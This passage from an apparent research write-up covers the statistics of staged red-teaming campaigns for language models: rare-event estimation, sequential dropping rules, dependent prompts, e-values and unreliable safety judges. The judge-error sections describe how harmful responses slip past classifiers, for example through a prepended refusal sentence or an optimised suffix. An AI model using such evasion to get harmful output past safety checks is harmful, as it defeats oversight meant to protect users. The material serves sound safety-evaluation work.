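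Suppose the modified model gives a harmful output half the time, and each of these outputs is 5,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original. Each harmful output then has a weight of 0.0002, and the average over all outputs, with harmless ones counted as zero, is 0.0001. Real weights vary a great deal, which is the main source of error. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that about 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities around 0.01%.

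For 100,000 prompts, 500 samples each would total 50 million draws, compared with 2.3 billion clean draws at that threshold. One modified model served all the requests in their dataset, so the team wouldn't need a new one for every prompt. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside team testing a commercial chatbot can't use it. As Yang and colleagues object, it also needs some harmful outputs beforehand to tune the modified model, and those are hard to get when failures are very rare.

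Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the modified model with a substitute signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. Their test events were mostly the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in the output, because they could calculate the true probabilities of such events independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

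That gain wouldn't carry over to a search through many prompts. Training the modified model for one event took 38,400 outputs, more than the 23,025 clean draws needed to drop a prompt at a threshold of 0.01%. The method makes sense for a handful of prompts where even a one-in-a-billion failure matters. The models were also small, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody has an equally clear substitute signal for "gives usable instructions for a weapon".

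The worst failure of importance sampling is hard to detect from the results. If the modified model reaches harmful outputs in one way while the original mostly reaches them in another, the samples look consistent but the estimate is far too low. Yang and colleagues show that the usual check, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, can show no problem in this situation. A red team would then confidently drop a prompt that does produce harmful outputs.

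Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need a modified model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses from the same prompt, all with equal weights. At intervals they pause and group the partial responses that seem to be heading the same way. They then copy responses in small groups and delete some in crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number. Each group's total weight stays the same, so each copy in a rare group carries little weight. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful responses to estimate the probability of harm. They prove that this estimate is right on average however they form the groups, although poor groups make it noisy.

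The gains so far are modest. On a small story-writing model and an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words of a story are a poor predictor of whether it will turn toxic. The better versions grouped the early text by the model's internal activations and switched to the score later, so this method also needs access to the model's internals.

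Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request with 1,024 samples per run. Their estimates differed by 14 to 26% from a reference based on 10,000 plain draws, compared with 31 to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. For the two more common kinds, with harm probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, plain sampling with the same budget should have had about the same spread as the weighted ensemble, or slightly less. The ensemble seems to have a clear advantage only for the rarest kind, at 0.25%, and five runs per setting are too few to say how large that advantage is.

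The weighted ensemble also suits a team that hasn't settled what counts as harmful, because the team can reuse its samples when the definition changes. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the score above which an output counted as toxic and reused their existing samples. At the lowest cutoff, the ensemble's estimates were off by 1 to 14%, while those from two methods aimed at the original, narrower definition were off by about 60%. A modified model tuned to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds the team adds later.

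None of these estimates fits directly into SMART. To compute L, the team has to know how probable its evidence is on a failing prompt and on a benign one. That takes two rates for yes/no verdicts, but a weighted estimate requires the whole distribution of its errors, which varies from prompt to prompt. It is safer to use these methods to allocate plain draws among prompts than to justify dropping any prompt. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest stopping sampling early on all but the riskiest queries, since their forecasts depend only on those.

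If a team uses the estimates to drop prompts, it should prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on very small models, with random inputs and a fixed output. Some methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another tended to overestimate, and it performed best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. In a staged search, an overestimate leads to extra draws or a false report that a reader can correct, while an estimate of zero removes the prompt permanently.

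## What happens when outputs are dependent?

The two error guarantees assume that prompts are independent, as are the draws on each prompt. Red-teaming data can violate both assumptions. Prompts are related if they share a template, paraphrase one another or rely on the same trick. Draws on one prompt are related if the server returns a stored answer, if the model is nearly deterministic, or if several outputs continue the same conversation.

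Related prompts are common in red-teaming. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 candidate attacks from 67 building blocks and corrected their cost estimates for redundant candidates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that many attacks form families with adjustable settings, so a published success rate may describe only one setting.

### Related prompts under the two rules

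The simple rule judges each prompt only by its own verdicts. Both average error rates stay below their ceilings even when prompts are related, because expected values add up regardless. If each of 100 failing prompts has at most a 10% chance of being dropped, the expected number dropped is at most ten, whether they are dropped one at a time or all together. The same reasoning applies to false reports, as long as each T is correct for a prompt with that record.

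This argument doesn't cover the FDR, because Wang and colleagues' proof for the FDR assumes that the other prompts carry no information about whether a given prompt is benign. When prompts are related, short lists can contain a much larger share of benign prompts than long ones, as in the earlier example where the FPR was 10% and the FDR was 28%.

The pooled rule can exceed even the FPR ceiling, because the decision on one prompt depends on the noise in the others. Suppose we test prompts A and B with α at 10% and repeat the campaign 100 times. In 20 of the repetitions, a temporary server fault makes prompts look more harmful than they normally are. The team doesn't know about the fault and calculates each prompt's T from that prompt's own record.

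| | Fault (20 campaigns) | No fault (80 campaigns) |
|---|---:|---:|
| T of prompt A | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Campaigns in which A is benign | 15 | 0 |
| T of prompt B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Campaigns in which B is benign | 1 | 16 |

Each T is correct on its own. For instance, A has the same record in all 100 campaigns and is benign in 15 of them. During the fault, the two T values average 0.10, so the pooled rule reports both prompts. Of these 40 reports, 16 (40%) are false. Without the fault, neither prompt qualifies yet. The simple rule would have reported only B, and only during the fault, and 5% of its reports would have been false.

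The pooled rule fails because B's low T allows A onto the list exactly when A's record is least reliable. Later batches may reach the 10% ceiling, so the team can't rely on them to lower the total. The same problem can occur at the other end of the ranking, where a shared run of safe verdicts lets the rule drop prompts that should have stayed.

### What the averages hide

Related prompts make a single campaign much less predictable, even when the average rates hold. Suppose the 100 failing prompts come from ten templates with ten prompts each, and the team keeps or drops each template as a whole. If each template has a 10% chance of being dropped, the MDR is exactly 10%. The binomial distribution gives the following probabilities for one campaign.

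| Failing prompts lost | Ten templates, kept or dropped whole | 100 independent prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35% | 0.003% |
| At least 20 | 26% | 0.2% |

There is also a 7% chance of losing 30 or more. A team that takes an MDR of 10% to mean it probably found about 90 would be badly wrong in many of these campaigns.

Sharing a template isn't enough to make missed prompts cluster. If all ten prompts in a template are failing but their draws are independent, missing one doesn't make the team more likely to miss another. Losses cluster when the prompts' draws tend to come out harmless together, or when all the prompts in a template rarely produce harm. With a perfect judge, if each of the ten prompts produces harm on 5% of draws, the first cut removes about eight of them.

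Real templates will fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians measure the effect with the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to red-teaming:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Correlation multiplies the variance of a total by this factor. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 100 prompts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. In the template example, the standard deviation of the number of missed prompts is 3.0 with no correlation, 4.1 with a correlation of 0.1, and 9.5 with perfect correlation.

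Dependence can have a large effect in ordinary language model tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, so the test's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

A team with few templates can't measure the correlation well either. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction, which tends to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) got better intervals from a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

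### The simulations with correlated noise

Wang and colleagues tested SMART on related items in simulations with 10,000 items and 200 data sets. They drew signal strengths between 2 and 4 and used three patterns of correlated noise. In the first, the correlation halved with each step along the list. In the second, it was 0.5 between neighbours, 0.4 between items two steps apart, and zero beyond that. In the third, a Gaussian process, it fell smoothly with distance.

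SMART kept the MDR below its target in all three settings. Its FPR was roughly on target in the first and third settings and somewhat above the 5% target in the second. The simple rule was too cautious in every setting and needed considerably more measurements. Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as limited and say firm conclusions would need more theory and simulations.

These correlations also span far fewer prompts than those a red team may face. The first two patterns roughly triple the variance of an average over a long list. A template with 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair would multiply the variance of its average by about 101. The simulations correlate only the noise and place the signals at random, whereas a template can make hundreds of neighbouring prompts fail together. The published results are averages over 200 data sets, so they don't show how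 much worse a single campaign can be.

### Several draws that are really one

Dependence between draws on the same prompt is more dangerous, because it makes T itself wrong. Suppose a cache returns the first output every time the team resends a prompt, and the judge always gives the same text the same label. In the running example, the first output of a failing prompt has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the team sees that output four times, counts four safe verdicts and drops the prompt. It loses 50 of the 100 failing prompts, compared with about six when the draws are independent.

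Dependence affects reports even more. If the judge wrongly flags a benign prompt's first output, three copies of that output are enough for the prompt to be reported. The team then makes the same 1,998 false reports it would make with one draw per prompt, and its FPR is almost 98%.

The draws don't have to be exact copies of each other for this to matter. If each draw after the first has a 20% chance of repeating the previous output, a failing prompt's chance of four safe verdicts rises from 6.25% to

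$$0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5)^3 = 10.8\%$$

The first cut alone then exceeds the 10% ceiling.

Some resemblance between draws is not a problem for SMART. Two outputs from a failing prompt are both more likely to be harmful than two outputs from a benign one, because they share a prompt. This is why Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent when estimating an average over many questions. SMART already accounts for this resemblance, since L compares how failing and benign prompts behave. The draws need to be independent only given the kind of prompt, failing or benign, that produced them.

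Kaur's example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those prompts, about half of the responses were affected. The published count can be used to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often responses are harmful.

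In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also samples the same prompts repeatedly and treats the outputs as independent, but calls this a practical approximation. Shared model state, temporary server effects and rate limits could correlate the outputs, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

A low temperature causes a similar problem. At temperature zero, repeated outputs are nearly identical, so further draws add little information. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test. If a model answers a true-or-false question with one word, it will give the more probable answer every time at temperature zero, and an answer with a 20% probability will never appear. A red team should therefore sample at the temperature that users will get.

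Draws from a conversation can also be dependent. Suppose the model's first reply determines whether its second is harmful. If the team generates the first reply once and then samples four second replies, those four give only as much evidence as one conversation. The team can either restart the whole conversation for every draw or treat the fixed opening as part of the prompt. The second option allows independent draws, but the result applies only to that opening.

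### When the model changes during the campaign

Wang and colleagues list SMART's need for stable behaviour as a limitation. They give the example of clinical trials, where a treatment's effect may differ from one stage to the next. Commercial models change too, and a provider may update one without renaming it.

An update can invalidate the team's earlier decisions. After four draws in the running example, the simple rule has dropped about 92,000 prompts. If the update then made one in a thousand of them fail, the team would miss about 92 failures on the new version, nearly as many as it set out to find.

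Old verdicts also continue to affect L for a long time. A prompt with three harmful verdicts and one safe one has an L of about 7,970. If the provider fixes the problem at that point, the simple rule drops the prompt only after 17 safe verdicts in a row.

A new model version can have fewer failures in one risk area and more in another. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 by counting the attacks that succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in a risk area. Ten of their expert-guided attacks met this standard for biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5.

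It is safest to test a fixed version and start again with L = 1 if it changes. If the team can't fix the version, it could repeat a small random sample of earlier prompts at every stage, including some it has dropped. A clear shift in these prompts' verdict rates would be a reason to stop combining old and new evidence.

### When earlier results inspire new prompts

When a red team finds a failing prompt, it often writes variations on it. These are more likely to fail than the original prompts were, so a single π no longer describes the whole set. The variations also distort the MDR. Suppose the original set has 100 failing prompts and the team misses 30 of them. If it then writes and reports 900 failing variations on the 70 it found, the MDR falls from 30% to 3%, even though the team has still missed the same 30 prompts.

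The team can avoid this by freezing each new group of prompts before testing it and giving it its own π and error rates. The original set then keeps its denominator. This stops easy variations from hiding earlier misses, but it doesn't make the groups independent.

When an expert chooses each probe after seeing the last result, Kaur suggests the stricter approach of counting a sequence of 100 probes as one trial. An independent repetition must start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Counting the probes as 100 trials would exaggerate the evidence from a search that found nothing.

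*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for audits of this kind. The auditor repeatedly picks a group of inputs that looks weak, samples a case from it, and updates a running measure of evidence. The tests control the false-alarm rate no matter how the auditor chooses the groups or when the audit stops, and they sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations.

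The conclusion is about whether some sufficiently large group performs below a threshold, so it doesn't provide a list of failing prompts. A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find such a group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists.

### Sampling by template and merging copies

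The team can prevent some dependence between prompts with little effort. If it sends all the prompts from one template in the same hour, a temporary fault affects them together. Randomising the order of the prompts and spreading each prompt's draws over time makes it less likely that one fault determines the results for a whole template.

The team can also sample by template. Suppose the 100,000 prompts come from 1,000 templates. If all prompts in a template behaved alike, testing one from each would be enough, and the simple rule would need about 4,500 draws instead of 453,500. But if only 10% of a template's prompts fail, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen prompts are all benign. Using template results to decide where to make additional draws is therefore safer than using them to drop untested prompts.

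*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates uncertainty intervals by resampling whole groups instead of individual observations. A red team could do the same with templates, although ten templates would be too few for a reliable interval. If the team combines each harmful request with several attacks, every prompt belongs to two groups, one sharing its request and one sharing its attack. Resampling only one kind of group does not account for the dependence within the other.

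Counting only distinct texts overcorrects for repeated outputs, because a model may independently produce the same short refusal many times. If four identical refusals count as one draw, L is 0.51 instead of 0.068, and the simple rule can't drop the prompt. A benign prompt that always gets the same refusal would therefore never be dropped. One harmful answer among 99 identical refusals would also count as one harmful output out of two.

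The team should merge only outputs that it knows came from the same generation, such as repeats of a cached response. Turning caching off is better still. To look for subtler dependence, the team can compare pairs of draws made in quick succession with pairs made days apart on the same prompts. If the pairs made in quick succession agree noticeably more often, either the draws aren't independent or the model has changed.

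### Using e-values for related prompts

E-values allow a team to control false reports when it doesn't know how the prompts are related. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the prompt is benign. The likelihood ratio L qualifies, because averaging it over the verdicts of a benign prompt gives

$$\sum_s P(s \mid \text{benign})\,\frac{P(s \mid \text{failing})}{P(s \mid \text{benign})} = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{failing}) = 1$$

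Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a reporting rule called e-BH. It ranks all *p* prompts from the highest L to the lowest, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value satisfies

$$L_{(k)} \ge \frac{p}{k\alpha}$$

The team reports the top *k* prompts. The following proof also appears in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025). If the list contains *R* prompts, each false report adds 1/*R* to the share of false reports. A prompt is on the list only if its L is at least *p*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most αL/*p*. Summing this over the benign prompts and taking expectations shows that the expected share of false reports is at most α. This step only adds expected values, so it works for any dependence between prompts.

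In the running example, the simple rule reports a prompt once its L reaches 8,991, which gives a list of about 96 prompts. For a list of that length, e-BH requires an L of about 10,400. Nearly every prompt that reaches the first threshold also exceeds the second, so the two lists are almost the same. Because e-BH doesn't need π, it also adapts when failures are rarer than expected. If only ten prompts were failing, e-BH's threshold for a list of 12 would be about 83,000, and weaker candidates would need more draws to reach it. The simple rule's FPR reached 25% in that case.

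The e-BH rule is slower to report prompts than the pooled rule. After four draws, it reports only the six prompts with four harmful verdicts, while the pooled rule reports 34. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual FDR is often far below the target, so it makes fewer discoveries. Wang and colleagues expect it to have much less power than SMART. But when failing prompts are rare, collecting more evidence on each of them adds little to the total number of draws.

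The "any dependence" that e-BH allows is dependence between different prompts, not between copies of one output. If the team counts four copies of an output as four draws, a benign prompt has a 2% chance of an L of 390,625. Its expected L is then about 7,800 instead of 1, so e-BH's guarantee doesn't hold.

For stopping rules, *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) assumes that each e-value remains valid given everything the team has seen, including the results for other prompts. A shared fault can violate this assumption, because after a burst of harmful verdicts on other prompts, the next verdict on a benign prompt may also be more likely to be harmful. The team can avoid the assumption by using only a prompt's own verdicts to decide when to stop sampling from it, and applying e-BH at the end.

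Tavyrikov and colleagues show that the guarantee breaks if each prompt is judged by the highest L it ever reached, which would ensure that extra draws never remove it from the list. In an example with two related hypotheses, the error rate was about 1.08 times the ceiling. One valid correction replaces the highest value *M* with √*M* − 1. For a list of 100 prompts in the running example, each would then need an *M* of about 100 million instead of an L of 10,000. Reaching that takes only about seven more draws per failing prompt, or roughly 700 in total.

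The guarantee also depends on knowing the verdict rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes *E-valuator*, a method that estimates its likelihood ratio from a calibration sample, so its guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over that sample. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to decide when to stop evaluating a language model, but it certifies the model's average risk, not a list of failing prompts.

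### Missed failures and whole templates

Wang and colleagues call the lack of a bound on missed failures an unresolved problem for e-values. Zhou and Liu (2026) prove in *On the Robustness of Bandit Multiple Testing* that their e-value method eventually finds at least a chosen share of the true signals, even if some measurements are corrupted. But with 1% corruption and error limits of 10%, the method starts with about 7,000 draws on each of 100,000 prompts, or 700 million in total. For yes/no verdicts, the proof also requires failing prompts to have a harmful-verdict rate at least 70 percentage points above the threshold.

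A simpler option is to report with e-BH and drop with the simple rule. The simple rule's limit on dropped failing prompts still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the team reports prompts or how the prompts are related. Any prompt that the team has neither dropped nor reported needs more draws, and counts as missed if the budget runs out. This combination seems better than the pooled rule when many prompts share templates, since pooling saved only 1.5% of the draws in the running example.

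E-values can also provide evidence about a template as a whole. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) combines dependent e-values by averaging them. Suppose ten prompts from one template each have one harmful verdict and an L of 25. Multiplying the ten values would give about 95 trillion, but the team could do that only if the values were independent. If the verdicts might all reflect the same accident, the valid combined value is the average, 25.

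Vovk and Wang use such averages to put a confidence limit on the number of false reports in a single list, again under any dependence. This helps a team judge the reports from one campaign, where an average rate can mislead. The limit doesn't cover failing prompts that the team dropped, so the 26% chance of losing two or more whole templates remains.

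## What happens when the safety judge makes mistakes?

In the running example, the judge wrongly flags 2% of the outputs from benign prompts. These errors have almost no effect, and the simple rule still reports only about three benign prompts by the end of the campaign.

A judge's mistakes do little damage when they vary from draw to draw, but a judge may also make the same mistake on nearly every output from a particular prompt. If it misreads first-aid advice about pesticides as instructions for poisoning someone, it will probably flag the next answer to the same question too. Drawing fresh outputs doesn't help here, although it would if the problem were a cache. More draws only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

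Research on algorithms that rely on unreliable comparisons covers both kinds of error. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) shows that if errors are independent, repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer makes all the answers correct with high probability, but adds that repetition can't remove persistent errors. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) analyses a model with persistent errors, in which repeating a comparison always gives the same answer.

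### Mistakes that repeat

A judge can misjudge an output because of its own randomness, something peculiar to that output, or something in the prompt that affects every output. Running the judge again on the same output reveals only the randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this randomness in a related task, choosing the better of two answers. With identical inputs and the temperature at zero, the judge changed its verdict 6.4% of the time on average. The changes clustered on close calls, and 40 of the 50 pairs of answers got the same verdict in all ten runs.

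A judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers the answer in one position. Its verdicts would be perfectly consistent and as biased as possible. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) used 4,051 repeat verdicts on school test questions to measure a judge's random error. Pass/fail verdicts changed between repeats for 2.6 to 6.6% of the questions, depending on their format. Repeat verdicts don't reveal a stable bias, so judges from other companies also rescored a sample.

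Some common causes of judge error are likely to recur across responses to the same prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) sorted the 329 errors of one response grader by apparent cause. Trigger words accounted for 143 of its 233 false alarms, and educational or explanatory framing for 63 of its 76 misses. Responses to a question about a violent film will probably all contain violent words. If an attack asks the model to write a chemistry lesson, every harmful answer will probably look educational.

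### The limits set by recurring errors

Suppose the judge flags every output from 0.5% of benign prompts and never flags any output from 10% of failing ones. It flags 2% of outputs from the other benign prompts and 50% from the other failing ones, as before. Among the 100,000 prompts, the judge is then always wrong about roughly 500 benign prompts and ten failing ones. The simple rule reports each of these benign prompts after three draws and drops each of these failing prompts after four.

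The team can find at most the other 90 failing prompts. Even if it finds them all and makes no other mistakes, its FPR is 500/590, or about 85%, and its MDR is 10%. If it also misses a tenth of the 90, the MDR is 19%.

For the general case, let *b* be the share of benign prompts that the judge always flags, and *m* the share of failing prompts that it never flags. If the team reports every prompt that the judge always flags, then

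$$\text{FPR} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)\,b}{(1-\pi)\,b + \pi(1-m)} \qquad\qquad \text{MDR} \ge m$$

Neither limit depends on the number of draws. To keep the FPR at 10% while finding 90 failing prompts, the team can make at most ten false reports, so *b* must be at most 0.01%, or one benign prompt in 10,000. The limit on the MDR is less restrictive if *m* is small. With an *m* of 5%, the MDR stays at or below 10% as long as the team loses at most 5.3% of the failing prompts that the judge can recognise.

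The two guarantees require T to be exact, so these limits don't contradict them. After three harmful verdicts in a row, the team calculates a T of 0.060, but in this example about 512 prompts have that record and 98% of them are benign. Recurring false alarms can also distort the estimate of π. A team that assumes all 590 consistently flagged prompts are failing will set π at 0.0059 instead of 0.001, which lowers the L required for reporting from 8,991 to about 1,500.

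The team could try to include recurring errors in its calculation of T. If the 90 failing prompts also got harmful verdicts on every draw, they would have the same records as the 500 benign ones, and T would settle at about 0.85 for all of them. The team would then never report any of them, which would keep its FPR under the ceiling but miss all 90 failing prompts.

Harm probabilities vary widely across prompts, and so do the rates at which a judge repeats an error, so the verdict records of failing prompts and wrongly flagged prompts will overlap. The team could in principle tell the two apart when the rates differ clearly, for example when failing prompts get harmful verdicts on only half of their draws and the judge wrongly flags the others every time.

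The simple rule can wrongly drop a failing prompt even if the judge errs on only some draws. Suppose a failing prompt produces harm on half of its draws, but the judge misses 70% of those harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The prompt then gets harmful verdicts on only 16% of its draws, just below the 17% at which the evidence has no drift, and the simple rule has a 50% chance of dropping it after four draws.

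E-values don't solve this problem either. If the judge flags every output from 0.5% of benign prompts, the average L across all benign prompts is at least 78 after three draws, while e-BH requires it to be at most 1.

### How accurate are the judges?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 model responses that three people had labelled. One was a classifier built for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It caught 97.4% of the harmful responses (its recall), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). The other three were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Their precision was 81 to 94%, but their recall was only 6, 17 and 65%. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have raised the recall.

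Gao also added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly flagged. Putting one refusal sentence before the unchanged harmful content reversed 39 to 88% of the general models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A red team could run into this by accident if an attack template makes the model open with a refusal or disclaimer before it complies. The judge may then miss the harm on every draw. However, adding an optimised string of 20 tokens to the end of the response reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts by the classifier.

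Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers them. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful responses in the first set and 3.9% in the second. JADES's own developers built the first set, while the developers of another of the six methods built the second, so JADES's lead on the second set is better evidence.

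Timm and colleagues' attack funnel is closer to a staged search. They checked its automated evaluator against 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful responses and missed 23.6% of successful ones (33% in biology). These rates and the overall agreement of 89% imply about eight false alarms and 58 misses, so the false-alarm rate in particular is based on few errors.

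If all those errors varied from draw to draw, the team would only need more draws. The judge would label as harmful 39% of the draws from a failing prompt that produces harm half the time, and 2.3% of the draws from a benign prompt. The minimum average number of draws for a benign prompt would rise from about 3.9 to 5.7.

The errors probably don't all vary in that way. If the evaluator had the same 33% chance of missing each successful biology response, even an attack that worked on every biology request would have an average measured success rate of 67%. Yet ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the 75% standard, which suggests the misses are concentrated on certain attacks or requests.

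Judges did worst on the largest set of human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) applied five kinds of attack to four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. For example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another.

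The same classifier was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test and 88% in one of Mu's. The difference probably comes largely from the screening, which had removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. We can therefore learn little from the audit about a judge's accuracy on a whole campaign, and nothing about the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. The audit is more relevant to the later stages of a search, when nearly every remaining prompt has already produced something that looked harmful.

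The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which reverses them. The counts are more plausible than the percentages because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

The audit also provides the most direct evidence of recurring errors. Judge accuracy varied greatly between requests, and on several the judges were consistently wrong despite agreeing almost unanimously. Schwinn and colleagues propose a benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. That makes sense for comparing models, but a red team that left out the hard requests would not search them for harmful outputs.

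Changing the judge can change the result of a campaign. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a program that runs stored attacks against a model and usually judges the responses with fixed rules such as keyword matching. They also scored the same responses with a language model. The two methods gave different verdicts on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

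Erez and colleagues then used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the unstable categories, the built-in rules agreed with it on 72% of responses, and the language-model judge agreed with it on 89%. In the "Misleading" category, the built-in rules agreed with the reference on only 2% of responses. More draws can't correct a fixed rule that is wrong about nearly every response in a category.

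They also estimate that judge error can shift success rates by up to 33 percentage points either way. The shift would be that large only if all of a judge's disagreements with the reference went in one direction, so it is typically smaller. The reference also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four misses.

### Why precision falls when failures are rare

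About 45% of the responses in Gao's test were harmful, so its precision figures don't carry over to a search in which nearly all responses are harmless. If a share *r* of responses is harmful, and the judge has recall *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

We can work out each judge's false-alarm rate from Gao's figures and then calculate its precision in a campaign where one response in 1,000 is harmful.

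| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16% | 83.5% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 13% | 81.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 94.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 1.0% |

If a judge had 94% precision in the test, 98% of the responses it flagged in the campaign would be false alarms. Training the judge on similar data helps, but not enough. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.56% of the test responses were harmful, five off-the-shelf classifiers had a precision of 5 to 50%. The best one reached 75% after further training. Its false-alarm rate was then about 1.1%, so its precision would fall to about 7% if only one in 1,000 responses were harmful.

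A judge's precision also depends on the kind of harmless material it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks. When attacks made up 2% of all cases, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard.

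The false-alarm rates in the table may therefore be too high for a campaign in which most outputs are plain refusals. A team should measure the rate on a random sample of its own outputs, but it can't realistically confirm in advance that *b* is as low as the 0.01% needed above. To do so with 95% confidence, it would have to check at least about 30,000 benign prompts and find no recurring false alarms.

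### Reading the reported prompts

False reports are much easier to correct afterwards. In the example with recurring errors, the team has about 590 reported prompts, which a few people can read. They should look at several flagged outputs from each prompt, because one harmful output doesn't show that a prompt is above the threshold. Schwinn and colleagues likewise advise collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. The extra outputs help a judge-only evaluation when the judge's errors vary, and give a human reader more evidence when the errors recur.

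Human readers need to be accurate too. To bring the FPR down to 10%, they can wrongly confirm at most ten (2%) of the 500 false reports. Two annotators for Mishra and colleagues gave the same label to 92.57% of 1,050 responses, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that they agreed on only 93 harmful responses, so the annotator who marked fewer would have rejected 42% of the responses the other had confirmed.

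Much of that disagreement may be about what counts as harmful, and a precise written definition would reduce it. Readers can make the same mistakes as judges. When two people checked 80 of the altered responses in Gao's study, they disagreed on five, all of which were still harmful. In two of these, the added refusal had misled one of the readers.

Reading the list doesn't recover the ten failing prompts that the judge never flagged. The early stages therefore need a judge that misses few failing prompts, even if it raises many false alarms. Judges for published benchmarks often raise few false alarms but miss more. For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) picked a judge partly for its low false-alarm rate and accepted that it might understate how often attacks succeed. That makes sense for reporting a success rate, but such a judge is a poor choice for deciding which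 prompts to drop because it can miss harmful outputs.

Gao's figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose a failing prompt produces harmful outputs on half of its draws, the judge's errors vary from draw to draw, and the team drops every prompt that gets four safe verdicts.

| First-stage judge | Failing prompts lost | Benign prompts kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 3.5% | 50% |
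| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 3.6% |

The classifier loses fewer failing prompts than the 6.25% a perfect judge would lose, because some of its false alarms keep failing prompts in the search. Its false alarms also send about 50,000 benign prompts to the next stage. The team could then use a more precise judge on the remaining prompts, either restarting their verdict records or calculating L with each judge's own rates.

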